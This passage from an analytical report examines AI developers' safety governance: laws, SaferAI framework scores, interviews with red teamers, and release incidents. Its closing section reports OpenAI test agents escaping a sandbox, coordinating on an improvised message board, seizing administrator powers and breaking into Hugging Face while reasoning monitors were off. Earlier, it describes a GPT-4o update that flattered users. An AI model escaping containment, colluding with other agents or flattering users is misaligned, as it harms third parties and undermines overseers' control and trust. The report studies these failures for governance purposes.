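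California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, the internal governance practices they use to ensure they follow it. Companies choose their own governance structure, as the law does not require them to have any particular body. A company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

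Basing fines on a company's own words gives its lawyers a reason to keep those words vague. A promise to consider a red-team test before every release, for example, is much harder to break than a promise to run one. But a $1 million fine is very little to these companies. Basu notes that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors on the day its president signed the White House accord. The embarrassment of an official finding would probably hurt a company more than the fine.

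SB 53 does more to get information to the board. Large developers must give employees who work on severe risks an anonymous way to report dangers internally, and must share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a manager played down a tester's finding, the tester could reach the directors through this channel without belonging to a separate team. But the channel covers only catastrophic dangers and violations of SB 53, so the finding about the late father's address would not qualify.

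South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in the same month and applies to Naver, Kakao and the Korean telecom operators. Companies that provide high-impact AI must have a risk management plan, have people supervise the system and keep records of their safety measures. Developers of the largest models must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and be able to respond to incidents. The Act allows but doesn't require companies to form an ethics committee, so Naver's three layers and Kakao's central risk body go beyond the structure it requires.

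| Rule or pledge | Bodies it names | Does it ask for separation? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Commitment | Internal team, external auditor or evaluator, board committee | Only for the auditor and the board committee | None |
| EU Code, Commitment 8 | Oversight body, risk-owning executives, a separate monitoring executive, internal audit or equivalent | Yes, between building models and monitoring their risks | Fines under the AI Act |
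| SB 53 | None | No, but employees' reports must reach directors | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Korea's AI Basic Act | None that is compulsory | No | Fines of up to 30 million won |

None of the four requires safety teams to have different people write the rules and do the testing, although the argument against self-review is among the easiest to explain and the remedy can be as simple as swapping two people's tasks. Legislators may think such a requirement too detailed for a law, but auditors have had similar rules for years.

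### How SaferAI scores a framework

SB 53 and the EU Code both rely on companies' own frameworks, so much of their effect depends on what those frameworks contain. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI developers manage risk, scored the frameworks of 12 companies that had promised at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit to publish one. Six other companies that made the promise, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had published nothing.

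The researchers used 65 criteria and gave 780 scores in total. Each criterion has a checklist and is scored at one of seven levels: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent. A framework gets 0 if it doesn't mention the subject, 25 if it covers part of it with few details, and 75 if it covers it well with minor gaps. Firm commitments score higher than phrases like "we may consider".

One criterion is whether a company has defined, at least in words, the most risk it will accept in each area. Meta scored 75 per cent because its framework lists the outcomes the company must prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from scams. xAI set its limit for misuse at more than one hundred deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. It scored 50 per cent because it set no limit for losing control of a system. Google DeepMind scored 10 per cent.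 Its framework refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining either term, and it explicitly sets no such limit for models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend.

One researcher gave the initial scores for risk identification, risk analysis and risk treatment, and another gave those for governance. Two more researchers then reviewed all the scores. The team calculated a score for each of the four areas by averaging its criteria, weighted by importance, and the areas count equally towards the total. Anthropic had the highest total of any company, at 34 per cent. It scored 26 per cent for risk identification, 21 for risk analysis, 41 for risk treatment and 49 for governance.

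These totals can distinguish a good framework from a poor one, but not two similar ones. If all 65 criteria had the same weight, raising one from 25 to 50 would add about 0.4 points to the total (25 ÷ 65). OpenAI's total was 33, so three borderline judgements could have put it ahead of Anthropic. Cohere came last with 8 and would need 25 more points on every criterion to match OpenAI.

The researchers' choice of criteria also affects the results. The criteria come from a 2025 paper by Campos and colleagues that adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and Siméon Campos also co-wrote the scoring study. The researchers describe the standard as aspirational, so a total of 34 per cent shouldn't be read as a failing grade. The study discloses that SaferAI had helped the Emirati company G42, which came third, write its framework. This is a small case of self-review,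 but anyone can check the result because the researchers published the quotation and reasoning behind every score.

### Governance on paper

Governance has the widest gap between what companies typically promise and the best that any of them promises:

| Company | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 34% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 33% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 18% |
| Nvidia | 23% | 16% |
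| Amazon | 21% | 18% |
| Naver | 18% | 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| Meta | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 20% |
| Magic | 10% | 11% |
| Cohere | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 18% |
| Best of each combined | 75% | 54% |

The last row combines the highest scores that any company got on each criterion. A company that copied its competitors' best governance commitments would score 75 per cent, nearly four times the median. The equivalent score for risk analysis is only 39 per cent. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance can draw on long experience in other industries, whereas parts of risk analysis for AI have yet to be developed. If so, companies can't easily blame their low governance scores on a lack of knowledge about good governance.

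The scores are lowest for the two roles that would challenge management, a dedicated executive risk officer and internal audit. Commitment 8 of the EU Code relies on these roles to check the people who build models. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer is 0. Anthropic got 75 per cent for describing a similar position in detail, and Microsoft, Cohere and G42 got 25 per cent each for mentioning a related role. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0 on internal audit.

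Board committees score better, with OpenAI and Naver both receiving 90 per cent for theirs. But Naver scored only 18 per cent for governance overall. Its 2024 framework included a board committee but gave little detail on who would keep the committee informed. The White House accord carries a similar risk, because a company can meet the deadlines largely by setting up new bodies.

The frameworks also often leave unclear who makes the final decision or who can veto it, and companies often reserve the right to act "as appropriate" on steps as serious as pausing development. No company scored more than 50 per cent for a policy of halting development when safeguards fall short. OpenAI promises to "halt further development" at its critical threshold but doesn't cover withdrawing a model already in use. Meta promises to stop if its safeguards fail, but only if its model would "uniquely enable"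 a catastrophe. xAI "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if it decides that the risks are "material and unjustifiable".

Every company scored 0 on whether it promises not to interfere with external evaluators' findings. Janssen's design for a separate red team depends on such a promise. A company could easily add it in one sentence, so its absence is more telling than most of the low scores. The new external auditors will need the same protection.

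These documents give red teams little role in looking for unfamiliar dangers. All twelve companies scored 10 per cent or less on searching for kinds of risk they hadn't already listed, and on using red-team findings in their models of how harm could happen. A red team that works from a fixed list of dangers, and whose results don't change the list, is doing something close to routine evaluation.

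### What a score can't capture

A company may do better or worse than it promises in its framework. When xAI released Grok 4, it published no model card, the usual report on a model's tests, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. By contrast, a company with careful testers and a thin framework would score too low. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can't tell the two kinds of company apart without independent audits.

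A high score also doesn't guarantee that a promised process is good. A company can get credit for committing to an outside audit and then choose an auditor who lacks expertise or independence. Amazon got the top score for protecting models against theft, 74 per cent, because it gave nearly three pages of detail on encryption and similar measures. That much detail probably reflects a serious security department, but a company with good technical writers could produce it too.

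The study assumes that better frameworks are associated with lower risk but has no data on harm to test this, so it can't show whether a company with a risk officer and internal audit releases safer models. It can show what a company has said it will do, which investigators need to know after something goes wrong.

Other rankings cover both what companies promise and what they do. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which outside experts grade developers. According to the SaferAI study, the Index has 33 indicators across six areas, and many of the indicators are unrelated to frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top grade, a C+, in the December 2025 edition, and they also lead SaferAI's table.

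The scorecards disagree about the lower-ranked companies. SaferAI gave Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20, while AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5 per cent and Google DeepMind 20. The AI Safety Index also rates Google DeepMind higher. The results differ because AI Lab Watch and the AI Safety Index count safety research and model cards, while SaferAI assesses only each company's framework. Meta's framework is more explicit about how harm could come about and about monitoring after release, whereas Google DeepMind's uses more phrases like "may be updated if deemed necessary". Both results can be right, because Meta had promised slightly more than Google DeepMind but had published less evidence of safety work.

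A single ranking is a weak basis for judging a company's structure, because it may cover only one document. Google DeepMind's 12 per cent for governance is a score for one document, and Google has described red teams and a launch forum in others. But those descriptions are outside its framework, so if SB 53 covers only the framework, the law could not be used to hold Google to them.

### Promises that changed

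Companies can rewrite their frameworks whenever they like, and Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker without a clear justification. Few frameworks include a change log. Without one, a reader can't tell whether a company removed a threshold because it proved useless or because it was inconvenient.

xAI's change looks bad because of its timing. A draft of its framework contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of hacking ability. The final framework came out in August without them. This doesn't prove that xAI dropped the thresholds because its model had crossed them, since they may have been badly chosen. But an independent risk officer would have been well placed to ask, and to put the answer on record.

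Google DeepMind and Anthropic gave much the same reason for loosening their safety frameworks. In its February 2025 version, Google DeepMind wrote that whether it adopted the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It argued that one company's safeguards do society little good if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without them. Anthropic's version 2.2, of May 2025, already had a similar clause. If another developer built a dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own because it would add little to the total risk.

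Anthropic went further in version 3 (February 2026), dropping its promise to pause training more capable models if its safeguards were inadequate. It argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It instead offered regular public risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals, and separately listed the measures it thought the whole industry should take.

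The argument has some force, since a pause by one company wouldn't remove the danger from the others, but every developer can use it at once. If each company measures its risk against its competitors', all of them can relax their standards together without any of them standing out as the worst. A standard that depends on competitors also makes it harder for a safety unit to stop training. Under the old promise, a tester could point to a rule that required training to stop, unless the company invoked its exception for competitors. Under the relative standard, the tester has to win an argument about what other companies are doing, and executives will usually know more about that.

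Companies have also started to keep more than one framework. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 alongside its main policy, and SaferAI scored the main policy because it was more comprehensive. OpenAI similarly has a Preparedness Framework and a Frontier Governance Framework. The reason can be innocent, since regulators want a particular format, but the result may be that a company risks a fine only for breaking the less demanding document.

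SB 53 should at least make changes to frameworks easier to follow. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, though the law sets no standard for the quality of the justification.

Naver is outside California's definition of a large frontier developer unless it trains much bigger models. Its ratings from SaferAI show how quickly such scores can go out of date. SaferAI gave Naver 90 per cent for the testing intervals in the company's 2024 framework. Under the July 2026 framework, the board committee still makes the final decision, so Naver would probably keep its high score for the committee. It would keep the score for testing intervals only if the 2024 rules are still in force, which is unclear.

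## What red teamers and responsible-AI staff report in interviews and surveys

A company may promise in its framework to run a red-team test before every launch, but outsiders can't learn from the framework what happens when a test finds a problem that is expensive to fix. Red teamers and the ethics and safety staff who work with product teams do know, and researchers have been interviewing them since about 2019. These interviews are the best available evidence on how findings get lost inside companies, but they come from small groups of volunteers, and the researchers generally couldn't check their accounts.

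For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who red-team generative AI or work closely with people who do. Eight worked inside technology companies. Two of these were pilot interviewees, and the other six were red teamers, or engineers or managers responsible for AI risks. The remaining nine interviewees were five university researchers, two people at outside red-teaming firms and two who worked on government projects.

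The 15 main interviewees in Ren and colleagues' study were between 20 and 35 years old, and more than half had been red-teaming for less than a year. The researchers found the first few through LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, then asked them to suggest others. They list each interviewee's role and type of employer, and several of the findings look different when in-house testers' complaints are separated from outsiders'.

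### Testers who work closely with the builders

Some of the interviews support keeping red teams separate. One interviewee said that red teamers who know how a model was trained tend to look for the faults its training suggests, and end up "getting into their defense trap and being less creative". Defenders of embedded testing usually argue that knowing the system helps testers find more. Both could be true if familiarity helps testers find ordinary faults but makes unusual ones harder to find. The interviewee was a university researcher, however, and may have been describing company teams from the outside.

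Company insiders described jobs that combined attack and defence. One safety researcher read about new threats, planned and ran simulated attacks, wrote up the results and suggested improvements to other departments. An engineer at a fashion company said her team attacked its app and then worked out where and how to fix it. Neither complained about this self-review or gave an example of a flaw that the team missed because of it. The interviews show that self-review happens, but only the general argument supports the claim that it does harm.

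The same engineer gave the clearest account of a conflict with a product manager. Her team tested a virtual try-on feature for clothes and make-up by simulating crowds of users who flooded it with commands, and by running it on weak networks. The early results fell short of Apple's requirements for its App Store, which put everyone under pressure. There was a running joke that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides. Here, though, Apple could refuse the launch, so the director couldn't settle the matter by overruling the testers. This protected the testers even though they had no separate reporting line.

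### Separate testers who still came under pressure

The study includes reports of managers who wanted the testers to lose. One interviewee said his boss implied that the red team shouldn't be too harsh, then hinted on the fifth day of the exercise that they needed to "let the blue team win" to avoid trouble later. The blue team defends the system and often includes the engineers who built it.

Another interviewee had tested weather prediction software. His team got in through a back door and paused the sensors that fed the AI system. The team also got the system to produce fake reports of weather disasters, which the leadership at first thought might be useful for social media promotion. Later the leaders were furious and ordered the team to stop. The interviewee said the flaw was in the system's architecture and the defenders could not fix it.

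Both of these interviewees worked for outside red-teaming firms, but having a different employer from the product team didn't protect them. The first man's pressure came from his own boss, who presumably wanted to keep the client. These stories are good evidence that separation fails when the people who pay for a test would prefer a clean result, though they are poor evidence that in-house testers are worse off. Hiring a contractor through the product division doesn't address this problem, but Janssen's design does, because an independent board committee commissions the red team.

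The weather team found and reported the flaw, but the leaders didn't act on it. A more independent team would have given the same report to the same angry leaders.

Eleven interviewees reported that red-teaming began after the software had been built, and four that it took place just before release. Managers have reason to be angry about a serious finding that late, because it means rebuilding something the company has already paid for and scheduled. Ren and colleagues therefore want red-teaming to run throughout development, as defenders of embedded testing do. But testers who join in the first month will know the builders' methods by the tenth, which adds to the worry about familiarity. A company could bring in some testers early and have others, who haven't seen the system, attack it before launch. That costs more, and the second group would still have to report to someone willing to delay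 the launch.

Ren and colleagues also describe red teams as small and outnumbered. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. The imbalance affects how many attacks a team can try, and it also means a junior tester has to tell a room of senior engineers that their work is unsafe. The evidence for a general pattern is limited, because the government project is the only case in which the paper directly compares team sizes, and the interviewees' own teams ranged from four people to fifty. The study also recruited interviewees through social media and personal referrals, which may have reached more interns than department heads.

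The work itself may keep teams junior, because a team that people try to leave will struggle to build experience or standing, wherever it sits on the organisation chart. Interviewees described hours of labelling violent or pornographic output, and most of their companies offered no formal psychological support. At one company, men who found the pornographic material distressing moved to other work or left, and managers gradually gave the task to women, whom they considered less likely to quit.

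### Testing against a list

A red team can find little if someone else decides what it may look for, even when the team is independent and well staffed and its tests are well timed. At one social media company, a team of four checked a generative AI system that wrote comments under users' posts. Each member monitored a set of banned keywords, and the team discussed only those keywords. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor public opinion online. The expert had to write prompts to see whether the chatbot would produce any of the terms.

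Either team could report complete success while the chatbot gave out people's home addresses. Any company can reduce red-teaming to the harms that a regulator has named, though lists of politically sensitive words may be particular to China. An employee of an e-commerce platform explained that safety violations are common and regulators are unlikely to single out one company, so on AI safety compliance "we'll aim to be the second least". Moving the testers to another department would not help, because they would still be measuring against the low standard the company has chosen.

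*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) combines evidence from earlier red-teaming exercises with controlled simulations. It found that the kind of risk named in the instructions changed what testers got out of a system about as much as the choice of system did. A report of few harms in some area therefore partly reflects the instructions, and the paper recommends that companies disclose, or at least describe, those instructions to anyone who has to interpret the results. At the phone company, the release reviewers would need to know whether anyone had asked the red team to try impersonating relatives.

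Managers can also narrow a search by demanding novelty. The manager of the expert who tested the government chatbot told them to use some imagination and avoid attacks already documented online, because the engineers would have fixed those. The engineers may have done so, but trying a known attack takes minutes, and the manager was taking their word for something a red team is supposed to check.

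At least one team in the study aimed for more than the minimum. Its company was developing an AI system for psychological therapy, and when a test user showed signs of distress, staff offered to meet the person and arranged for a counsellor to follow up. This care depended on the people involved, and the interview doesn't show whether the team could have stopped a launch.

### Ethics staff between 2019 and 2022

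Earlier studies mostly interviewed people who worked on fairness, transparency and similar concerns, often under the title "responsible AI". Most advised product teams and didn't attack systems. Their accounts predate most of today's safety units, but describe in more detail what happens after someone raises a problem.

Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations, mostly in late 2019. Twenty-one were in the United States. Fourteen worked on their initiatives alone, and 11 did so outside their official jobs. Their companies usually acted only after outside pressure, so some staff brought hypothetical headlines to meetings and asked what would happen if the investigative newsroom ProPublica found out. It was often unclear who was responsible for a problem. The usual performance measures, such as clicks and new users,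 did not count prevented harms.

The researchers then presented early results at a machine learning conference and asked 13 small groups to design something better. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from individual employees to board members, to have a veto over AI systems that nobody could overrule for other reasons. Participants had chosen to attend a session on responsible AI, so their support for a veto isn't surprising, and no one in the exercise had to deal with the consequences of a misused veto. Their answers do show that people close to the work thought they lacked the right to make decisions, which a better reporting line wouldn't have given them.

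Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, reached similar conclusions from 25 interviews, four of them with machine-learning staff who had no ethics role. They also spent about 40 hours at industry talks, conferences and webinars in 2022. Product teams were mostly friendly to the ethics staff, but problems arose when advice threatened a launch date. A former ethics worker at a large company said that sometimes no vice president would support the team in "getting in the way of somebody's product launch". Others said product teams came to them only after training the model, when a major change was hardest to make. The same people reported good experiences when a team consulted them at the design stage.

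Measurement was the second obstacle. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to show that leaving a harmful feature alone would lose the company more money than slowing it down. He never saw strong enough evidence. Nobody asked the product team to prove that the feature was safe. When ethics staff introduced tools for checking fairness, engineers asked what score they had to reach, and often there was no agreed answer. Red teams can measure their results more easily because they can count successful attacks, such as four in twenty tries.

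Reorganisations also made work harder for ethics staff without formal authority. They depended on knowing which engineer would listen and which manager had influence, and they lost some of those relationships each time. One intern had three bosses in three months. A written right to delay a launch would survive a reorganisation better than a good relationship with the product manager, provided the company reassigned the right along with the staff.

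Individuals carried the risk of reporting problems because they had so little formal backing. One interviewee, who had started the AI ethics work at his company, left because he expected to spot a problem just before or after a launch and have no protection if he reported it. His case suggests that companies can also lose findings when their most careful testers resign.

Ali and colleagues also spoke to a director who had never consulted his company's fairness team. He argued that a small team couldn't keep auditing every product, and that launches already went through reviews with their own metrics. His point about capacity is reasonable, and the number of products Microsoft now reviews shows that it still applies. But he also said he had never seen an ethical problem around a launch, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.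 The researchers separately wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company.

A few interviewees worked at companies with a more formal process, which used an early impact assessment to identify sensitive products and send them to a committee for approval. They mostly liked it because it caught problems that an untrained team would have missed. Their experience is encouraging for release review, but they were few and wanted such a process to succeed.

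### What had changed by 2025

The best update is *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 empirical studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who build or oversee AI in companies. Before about 2022, staff often described fairness tests that they had improvised or that individual enthusiasts had started. In studies published since 2023, more of them describe dedicated jobs, established test procedures and internal policies, and some companies count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets. One researcher interviewed the same 26 AI developers in 2020 and 2023, and they felt that people around them had come to treat AI ethics as more important. Repeat interviews with the same people are stronger evidence of change than comparisons between different groups, but they are rare in this literature.

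The influence of responsible-AI staff has improved less. More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies give responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Staff still report that they have too few people and too little time, and that leaders push back when responsible-AI work would cost money or delay a launch. Some companies have set up boards to review algorithms, but these are still fairly rare and often lack clear authority or resources. Deng and colleagues warn of "symbolic compliance", in which a company adopts committees and documents that satisfy a regulator without changing its decisions. They cite earlier research on American employers, which responded to anti-discrimination law by building up personnel procedures. Courts accepted these procedures as evidence of good faith, whether or not employers treated employees differently.

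The 120 papers aren't independent confirmations, because many of the studies recruited similar people in similar companies and asked about obstacles, which made them likely to hear about some. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have published studies of the kind they were reviewing, so they were partly assessing their own field's work. This doesn't make the summary wrong, and a Microsoft researcher has no obvious reason to exaggerate how little support such staff get.

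Little of the evidence in the review could establish an effect. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average, and only two included a controlled experiment. Few covered generative AI specifically, and only nine included participants from Asia, which makes Ren and colleagues' interviews more valuable than their number suggests. Deng and colleagues call for future research at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in particular, because their pace and the stakes may create different problems. Staff at the companies with the most detailed safety frameworks are therefore among the least studied.

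### Who agrees to be interviewed

Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many refused because they had signed non-disclosure agreements, because company lawyers had advised against it, or for reasons they didn't give. Four participants wouldn't allow a recording. Those who weren't interviewed could include people with worse experiences who were afraid to describe them, and people with no complaints who saw no reason to take part. These groups would bias the results in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

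Referrals add to the problem, because people tend to recommend colleagues who share their views. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) notes that earlier research mainly studied "champions", who were already committed to responsible AI. Ordinary engineers, who may think the subject doesn't concern them, seldom appear, and neither do the managers whom the champions blame. Ren and colleagues didn't interview the boss who wanted the blue team to win, and he might have said that the attacks were unrealistic or outside the agreed scope. Interviewing the tester, the product manager and the release reviewers about the same launch would be far more informative than tripling the number of interviews with testers.

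Interviews also rely on memory, and people describe their work as tidier than it was. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), based on 22 interviews, tries to limit this problem. Before each interview, the researchers read any papers and dataset descriptions the participant had published, then asked about the decisions behind them. The method is sensible but works best for people who publish. Several participants were students, and testers whose reports never leave the company have nothing the interviewer can read.

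The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has designed a survey for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta that could fill part of the gap. Anonymity encourages frank answers but makes it hard to tell whether respondents work at these companies. AIWI plans to recruit through channels where it can partly verify respondents, include questions that only an insider could answer, and remove contradictory responses. A related campaign post, *Call on AI Companies: Publish Your Whistleblowing Policies*, reports from interviews with current and former insiders that many employees don't know, understand or trust their company's internal arrangements for raising concerns. The campaigners want companies to publish those policies, so they have an interest in finding distrust. If they are right, California's requirement for an anonymous reporting channel will achieve little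 until staff know about the channel and trust it. Dismissed or departing staff have also described these companies in public statements, but they are often in dispute with them.

Interviews are useful for showing how red teaming can go wrong. A single credible account of a boss asking testers to fail on purpose is enough to establish that this happens and to suggest a rule against it, but not to establish how often it happens. Seventeen interviews also can't show whether companies with separate red teams release safer products, because the researchers didn't compare products and testers rarely learn what harm their findings prevented.

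### What experts and directors report

Surveys reach more people than interviews and put the same questions to everyone, but most cover opinions or paperwork. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues invited 92 experts from AI developers, universities and civil society to judge 50 statements about what leading developers should do. Fifty-one replied, and 98 per cent of them agreed at least somewhat that developers should red-team their models, commission outside audits of them and assess risks before deployment.

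Such near-unanimity is useful to a regulator who wants to call these practices normal, but it isn't evidence that the practices work. The experts may have agreed partly because the statements left the hard questions open. Under them, a team that reports to the product manager and tests against a keyword list would still count as a red team. Published guidelines can be similarly vague. Deng and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe, whose companies struggled to use large technology firms' responsible-AI guidelines because the guidelines didn't correspond to particular stages of development.

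Boards have given AI more time than structure. In NACD's *2025 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2025), from the National Association of Corporate Directors in the United States, more than 62 per cent of respondents said that their full board now set aside time for AI. A table from the survey, in NACD's *Governance Surveys*, gives the answers of 146 respondents about what their boards had done:

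| Step | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Adopted an AI governance framework | 36% |
| Wrote AI oversight into committee charters | 27% |
| Had an audit done of where the company uses AI | 23% |
| Set metrics for management's reports | 6% |
| Created a technology committee to oversee AI | 6% |

The largest companies may be further along. Latham & Watkins' *Recent Developments for Directors* (2026) reports that nearly half of Fortune 100 boards, which oversee the biggest US companies by revenue, have assigned AI oversight to a particular committee. The two figures cover different groups of companies at different times, so the difference between them isn't evidence of growth.

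NACD's respondents serve on the boards of all kinds of listed companies, most of which presumably buy their AI, so the survey is weak evidence about AI developers. Its most worrying result is still the 6 per cent for metrics, or nine of 146 respondents. Directors who discuss AI without having settled what management must report will hear whatever management chooses to tell them. The published answers don't show whether any director had ever heard about a failed test from the person who ran it.

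## Release decisions and incidents in which the structures were tested

Interviews and surveys record what people remember or believe about their companies, while post-mortems, leaked documents and court filings give more direct evidence of decisions. For a particular launch or accident, outsiders can use these documents to investigate whether anyone found the problem, whether the people in charge heard about it, who decided, and what the company changed afterwards. Most of the cases below involve OpenAI, which has had very public failures and published long accounts of several of them.

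### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday, had noticed the problem by Sunday, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the launch, explains how the update came to be released.

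Before the launch, OpenAI ran stored test questions on the model, with generally good results, and gave it to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Staff who know how the model is supposed to behave also chatted with it, and some reported that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, although researchers elsewhere in the company were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. With only the testers' unease as grounds for holding back the update, OpenAI launched it, a decision it now calls "the wrong call".

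The people deciding did hear from the testers, and a separate reporting line would not obviously have changed the result. The testers had only a feeling that something was "slightly off", which is easy to overrule when everyone else has numbers, whoever the tester works for.

The numbers were also less independent than they looked. The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI considered similar ratings in the user trial. The trial was therefore partly a self-review, and a model that had learned to please people was likely to do well in it.

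OpenAI's safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. Tests for other misbehaviour, such as deception, mainly tracked progress. OpenAI used red-teaming for its most capable models and for risky new features, and it considered this update fairly subtle. The fault was that the model flattered users who asked for advice. Those users weren't attacking anything, so the fault fell outside every category of testing that could block the launch.

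OpenAI has since promised to treat personality, deception and reliability as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the user trial looks good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests and, in some cases, an earlier trial with volunteers. These changes are sensible, but OpenAI refers to the decision-maker only as "we", so outsiders still can't tell who weighed the testers' unease against the trial results or who would do so next time.

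That decision is also easy to judge too harshly. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in the year before its post-mortem, and it hasn't said how often testers felt that something was slightly off. If they felt this about most of the updates, the feeling was a poor guide, but if they felt it only once, ignoring it was a serious mistake.

### Meta's rules for its chatbots

In August 2025 Reuters reported that an internal Meta document allowed the company's chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic role-play with children. The document, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, runs to more than 200 pages and defines what staff and contractors should accept from the chatbots when they build and train them. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had reviewed and approved the rules (Reuters, via Global News).

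Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesperson, Andy Stone, called such content "inconsistent with our policies", according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens*. Meta later had its chatbots refuse to have romantic conversations with teenagers or talk to them about self-harm.

Stone's explanation is hard to reconcile with the signatures. Either the approvers missed the passages, or they read and accepted them, or other Meta policies contradicted the passages and nobody compared the two. Because the document was so long and several departments signed it, each could easily have assumed that another had thought about children. Additional signatures don't help much unless a specific person is responsible for each page.

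Testing the chatbots against these standards would not have exposed the fault, because the standards allowed a chatbot to flirt with a child. Someone at Meta may have objected before the approvals, but any objection had less effect than a journalist's questions.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. The test put agents in a sandbox, a set of isolated computers meant to keep them off the internet. The agents escaped, coordinated through a message board they had improvised on one of OpenAI's servers, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

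OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. Together with Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), it gives a fairly full record of what the staff knew:

| Date in 2026 | What people saw or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team at OpenAI sees an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to ExploitGym and the message board, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
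| 5 July | After an outage, responders discover that agents have gained administrator powers over the server, and take it offline |
| 7 July | The cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8–13 July | Agents reach the internet again and break into Hugging Face |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in. OpenAI gets in touch as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19–21 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to its own agents. It tells Hugging Face and then the public |

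OpenAI's staff therefore found the problem about six weeks before the break-in, but didn't tell the right people. The responders on 27 June knew that the agents were using a message board, but the leaders in charge of the response on 5 July did not realise that it existed or why it mattered. Their staff repaired the server, which happened to wipe the board, and the tests started again. The agents had a new board about a day later.

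Part of the problem was probably that the alerts went to security staff, whose job is to fix vulnerabilities in servers. A researcher who studies model behaviour would have noticed that agents meant to work alone were cooperating. Fixing the server would not stop them from trying to do so again. OpenAI now acknowledges that such behaviour doesn't fit neatly into its categories for safety or security incidents.

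The advice of 27 June is harder to judge, since the responders didn't know what would follow. But they had more incentive to let the test run than to stop it, because an on-call engineer who stops an expensive test for nothing will have to explain why, while one who lets it run usually won't. OpenAI's plan to "clarify decision rights" for these incidents suggests that it wasn't obvious who could stop a test.

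No release review would have caught this, because the model behind most of the break-in was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Many of the structures that companies describe in public take effect shortly before a launch, but a model can do damage long before then, even if no launch is ever planned.

#### The warnings from staff

OpenAI had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags dangerous intentions, but did not run it on these hacking tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company had deliberately switched off other safeguards because a model that refuses to hack can't show how well it hacks. That is a good reason to turn off refusals, but it doesn't justify running the tests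 without this monitoring.

Months earlier, two employees had told top executives in emails seen by The New York Times that they worried OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to the Times text in Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The employees said the company added no security measures in response.

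If that account is right, it is the clearest example in these cases of executives deciding a safety question to meet a release date. The employees found a weakness and reported it in writing to people who had the power to fix it but also had a deadline. A separate reporting line might have added only a listener with no launch to worry about. The connection with the break-in is weaker than the newspaper's story suggests, because the executives wanted to hurry models meant for release, and the model mainly responsible for the break-in was not meant for release.

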